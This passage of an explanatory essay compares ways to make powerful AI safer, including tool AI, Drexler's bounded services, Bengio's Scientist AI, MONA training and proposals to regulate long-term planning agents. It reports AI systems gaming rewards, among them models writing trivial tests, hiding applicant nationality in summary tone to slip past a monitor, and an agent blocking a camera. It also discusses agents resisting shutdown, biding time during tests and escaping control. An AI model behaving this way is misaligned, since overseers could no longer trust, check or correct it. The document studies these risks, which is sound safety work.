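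Karnofsky had also sketched a tool as a short program. Like the navigation program, it predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, but it only reports the best one. An agent would carry out that action, so a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by changing one line. In his reply, Yudkowsky called such a system a planning oracle, which fits because the program still searches through plans.

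The navigation tool ranks routes by what would happen if the driver took them. It doesn't calculate what would happen if it displayed one route or another. This matters because, without that step, nothing in its ranking favours misleading the driver in order to stay switched on.

The plans themselves can still be dangerous. A driver can see that a suggested route goes through a lake, but a long plan is harder to check. Suppose a company asks for a way to double its sales and receives a plan with 400 steps. One step gives the sales software control of its own servers, because sales would fall if somebody switched the software off. The tool's search would find this step just as an agent's would. If nobody at the company understands why the step is there, human approval provides little protection.

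### Separate services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could instead get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. A set of these services could even develop better AI. To build a hospital, for example, people might ask one service for designs, another to check that the floors will bear the load, and a third to estimate the cost. Each would stop when it finished its task, so it would have little to gain from staying on, much like the machine with a three-step horizon in the switch-off example.

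Carlsmith answers that parts that don't plan can combine into a system that does. His example is an AI strategist for a company, built from separate services. One service lists possible strategies, another predicts how customers and competitors would react, and a third scores the predictions by profit. A short program then passes the best strategy to other services that send emails and place orders. None of these services plans alone, but together they use a model of the world to select actions for their consequences. If that model also includes the directors' wish to shut the strategist down, the combined system can predict that a shutdown would reduce profits and look for ways to prevent it.

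Developers already build language-model agents in a similar way. The safety of Drexler's proposal therefore depends on how the services are connected. If people read the predictions and choose the strategy themselves, they supply the goal and can notice a bad plan. Each connection a company automates saves time but removes one of these checks.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict but not act. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances* (the actions available to it), and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only give the probability of an answer.

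It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about what caused the observed data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The system would give each theory a weight proportional to

(probability of the data if the theory is true) × (prior probability of the theory)

The prior favours simple theories by halving a theory's probability for each additional bit needed to state it. The answer to a question is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by these probabilities.

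Suppose that two theories explain the laboratory data on a new solvent equally well, but the second takes one more bit to state, so the first gets a weight of 2/3 and the second 1/3. The first theory implies a 1 per cent chance that using the solvent will poison a river, and the second implies a 40 per cent chance. The system would answer with the weighted average, 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 40 = 14 per cent. A system that used only the simpler theory would answer 1 per cent, and a factory that refused any risk above 5 per cent would then use the solvent.

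Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to separate what people write from what is true. A language model trained on "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is correct. This is meant to let it learn from human text without taking on human aims.

A prediction can still influence events. A published election forecast, for example, might change how people vote. One proposed solution is to ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. Another is to keep the real consequences of its answers from ever affecting its training, so that training can't favour answers for their effects.

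LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, calls this second property *consequence invariance* in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The release announces a formal argument, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain conditions hold. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate its dishonesty across many separate answers. Training would not encourage this, and would penalise the inaccurate probabilities that the deception required.

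This argument is a good reason to think a predictor would be safer than an agent trained to get results, but it isn't yet evidence about a working system. LawZero says the argument rests on assumptions and has proposed experiments to test them. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories about narrow subjects, short enough for a fairly small network to generate. Nobody has shown these methods would work for a model of the whole world.

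A trained network would also only approximate the right probabilities. The proposal's safety depends partly on each question having one correct answer, so that the system cannot select answers to serve a goal. An imperfect network's answers can deviate from the correct ones, which leaves some room for such selection. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to reduce these errors, whereas they think it makes agents more dangerous.

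Even a perfect predictor would need some ability to plan, because to predict a skilled strategist's next move, it would have to work out which moves serve the strategist's goal. A user could exploit this by asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. Bengio and colleagues recognise that this would turn Scientist AI into an agent. They suggest using a second copy of the system as a *guardrail*, which would estimate the probability that an answer leads to harm and withhold the answer if the probability is too high.

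Bengio and colleagues also want to put this guardrail on other companies' agents, which LawZero intends to be the system's first use. A predictor could then be valuable even if people kept building agents. But Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so the slower development of predictors could become a problem. Someone with a copy of the system could also remove the guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues call for laws and security measures too. LawZero's formal argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that people build around it.

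### Rewarding only short-term results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the agent but change what its training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the reward it brings now and all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses only

score for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

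The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. An agent can still learn a long plan this way, as long as the overseer understands why each step is useful.

In the switch-off example, ordinary training over 10 steps would favour disabling the switch, because that leads to 9 units instead of 3. Under MONA, disabling the switch yields nothing immediately and the later units don't count, so training would favour disabling it only if the overseer thought that was a good idea.

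Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on thorough tests that neither model saw in training.

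In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the same finances more negatively for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

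The third experiment by Farquhar and colleagues used a simple program in a grid world. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended solution takes 10 steps and blocking the camera takes 30, they earn 0.9 and 1.7 points, so an agent that counts all its future rewards prefers to block the camera. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended, while agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera.

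The result depended on where the approval came from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, even though its training was still short-sighted, because summaries containing the hidden information led to better decisions and so earned more approval. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without being told whether it worked.

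The experiments were small. Two had only two steps, and the third took place in a toy world. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and outputs the expected answer. The model can even be rewarded for making a bad action look good to the overseer.

A system trained with MONA could also plan over a longer horizon than its training used. MONA removes the reward for long-term schemes, but a model might have picked up a long-term aim elsewhere, perhaps from the character its developers gave it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a model could still carry out schemes that MONA doesn't encourage.

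### The advantages of agents

The safety MONA provides limits what a system can learn. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert observers and later proved to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct cheating by those systems.

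The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools partly because they can act without waiting for a person. If a task takes 1,000 actions and a person spends a minute approving each one, approval alone takes nearly 17 hours. An agent that acts without approval and needs a second per action finishes in about 17 minutes. Branwen also argued that agents can learn better because they choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on.

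The second advantage is less certain. Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor could also help design experiments by working out which result would best distinguish between competing theories. People could then run the experiment and report the outcome. This would keep much of the benefit of choosing the data, but would be slower than letting the system run the laboratory.

Carlsmith argues that we should expect AI systems that plan, because many of the tasks people most want done require it. Running a factory or winning an election means pursuing an objective for months while circumstances change, and a system that can do this alone is worth more than one that needs constant direction. Developers who want only a tool that doesn't plan also have to make sure that training hasn't produced planning as a by-product.

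Companies' choices so far support Gwern and Carlsmith. The leading developers have turned to general-purpose agents, and the main alternative has yet to produce a working product. But customers who want agents don't necessarily want ones with long-term goals. A customer who wants a program debugged by the afternoon gains nothing from an agent that has goals for next year.

### Planning supplied by people

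People can also supply the planning that an AI lacks. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system with superhuman skill at breaking into computers and no goals of its own. Officers choose the targets, decide when to act and respond to the other side's actions. The agency and its system together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, although the system alone has only advanced capability. Similarly, the malicious software Stuxnet sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges without doing any planning itself.

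Removing goals from AI therefore changes which danger people face from powerful AI, but doesn't remove the danger. The agency's officers have to sleep, communicate and agree with one another, so they can direct only a limited number of operations, and investigators can look for their messages and payments. Laws already apply to them. An agent that plans for itself doesn't have these limits. But misuse could come sooner, because it requires only a capable system and someone willing to direct it. An entirely honest Scientist AI that could predict how a pathogen would spread might still help a person build a weapon.

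### Rules about planning

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and colleagues (2024) propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They are most concerned about agents trained to maximise reward, which they say would have a strong incentive to take control of the reward if people might withhold it. They argue that long-term planners in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control.

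The usual alternative to a ban is to test each system and approve the safe ones. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this would work for very capable planners. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes the difficulty of finding out whether a system would escape human control without giving it a chance to do so. The system may recognise a fake chance and behave well until the test is over, but a test that offers a real chance could itself cause the disaster.

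The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. The agents attacked a real company during a test, so testing can be dangerous. But the test revealed what the agents were willing to do, whereas Cohen and colleagues are worried about systems capable enough to hide this.

A ban would need a way to identify the forbidden systems. Goal-directedness is difficult to measure, so a regulator may not be able to tell from a network's behaviour or weights how far ahead it plans. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computation used in training. He considers this a poor guide to planning, because modern agents get much of their ability from computation they do while working on a task. A model trained with less computation could plan better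 than one trained with more if it searches for longer.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators would allow sequences of *T* actions only after they had good evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very little risk. Developers would submit a list of the actions an agent can take, the maximum number it can take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could exclude internal reasoning and cover only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a request to another program. When the agent reached its limit, it would stop or ask a person to supervise its next actions.

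An inspector can check compliance with this rule by counting actions, without knowing what the agent wants. The rule also limits harm from agents that have the right goal but a faulty world model. Evidence of safety would be harder to get than a count of actions. An agent with only 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, so developers could try only a tiny fraction of them. An agent could also behave well for *T* − 1 actions because it was waiting for a better opportunity. Osogami mentions agents that wait until a set date to misbehave. The problem Cohen and colleagues see in testing also applies to his safety evidence.

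Agents could also evade the limit by dividing up the work. One agent might take 50 actions and leave instructions for another, so Osogami would count their actions together. He admits he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. What counts as a single action also matters, because an agent that can run any program it writes could do thousands of things in one step. He would not allow anyone to deploy an agent whose possible actions are too open-ended to check. Applied strictly, this rule could exclude many coding agents that companies now sell.

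The European Union's AI Act identifies the most powerful models mainly by training computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is over the threshold whether or not anyone uses the model as an agent.

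The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", but it covers spam filters as well as planners. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Under the code, developers assessing systemic risks should consider capabilities such as long-horizon planning and tendencies such as pursuing goals and power. Cohen and colleagues propose forbidding systems that plan too well, but neither document does this.
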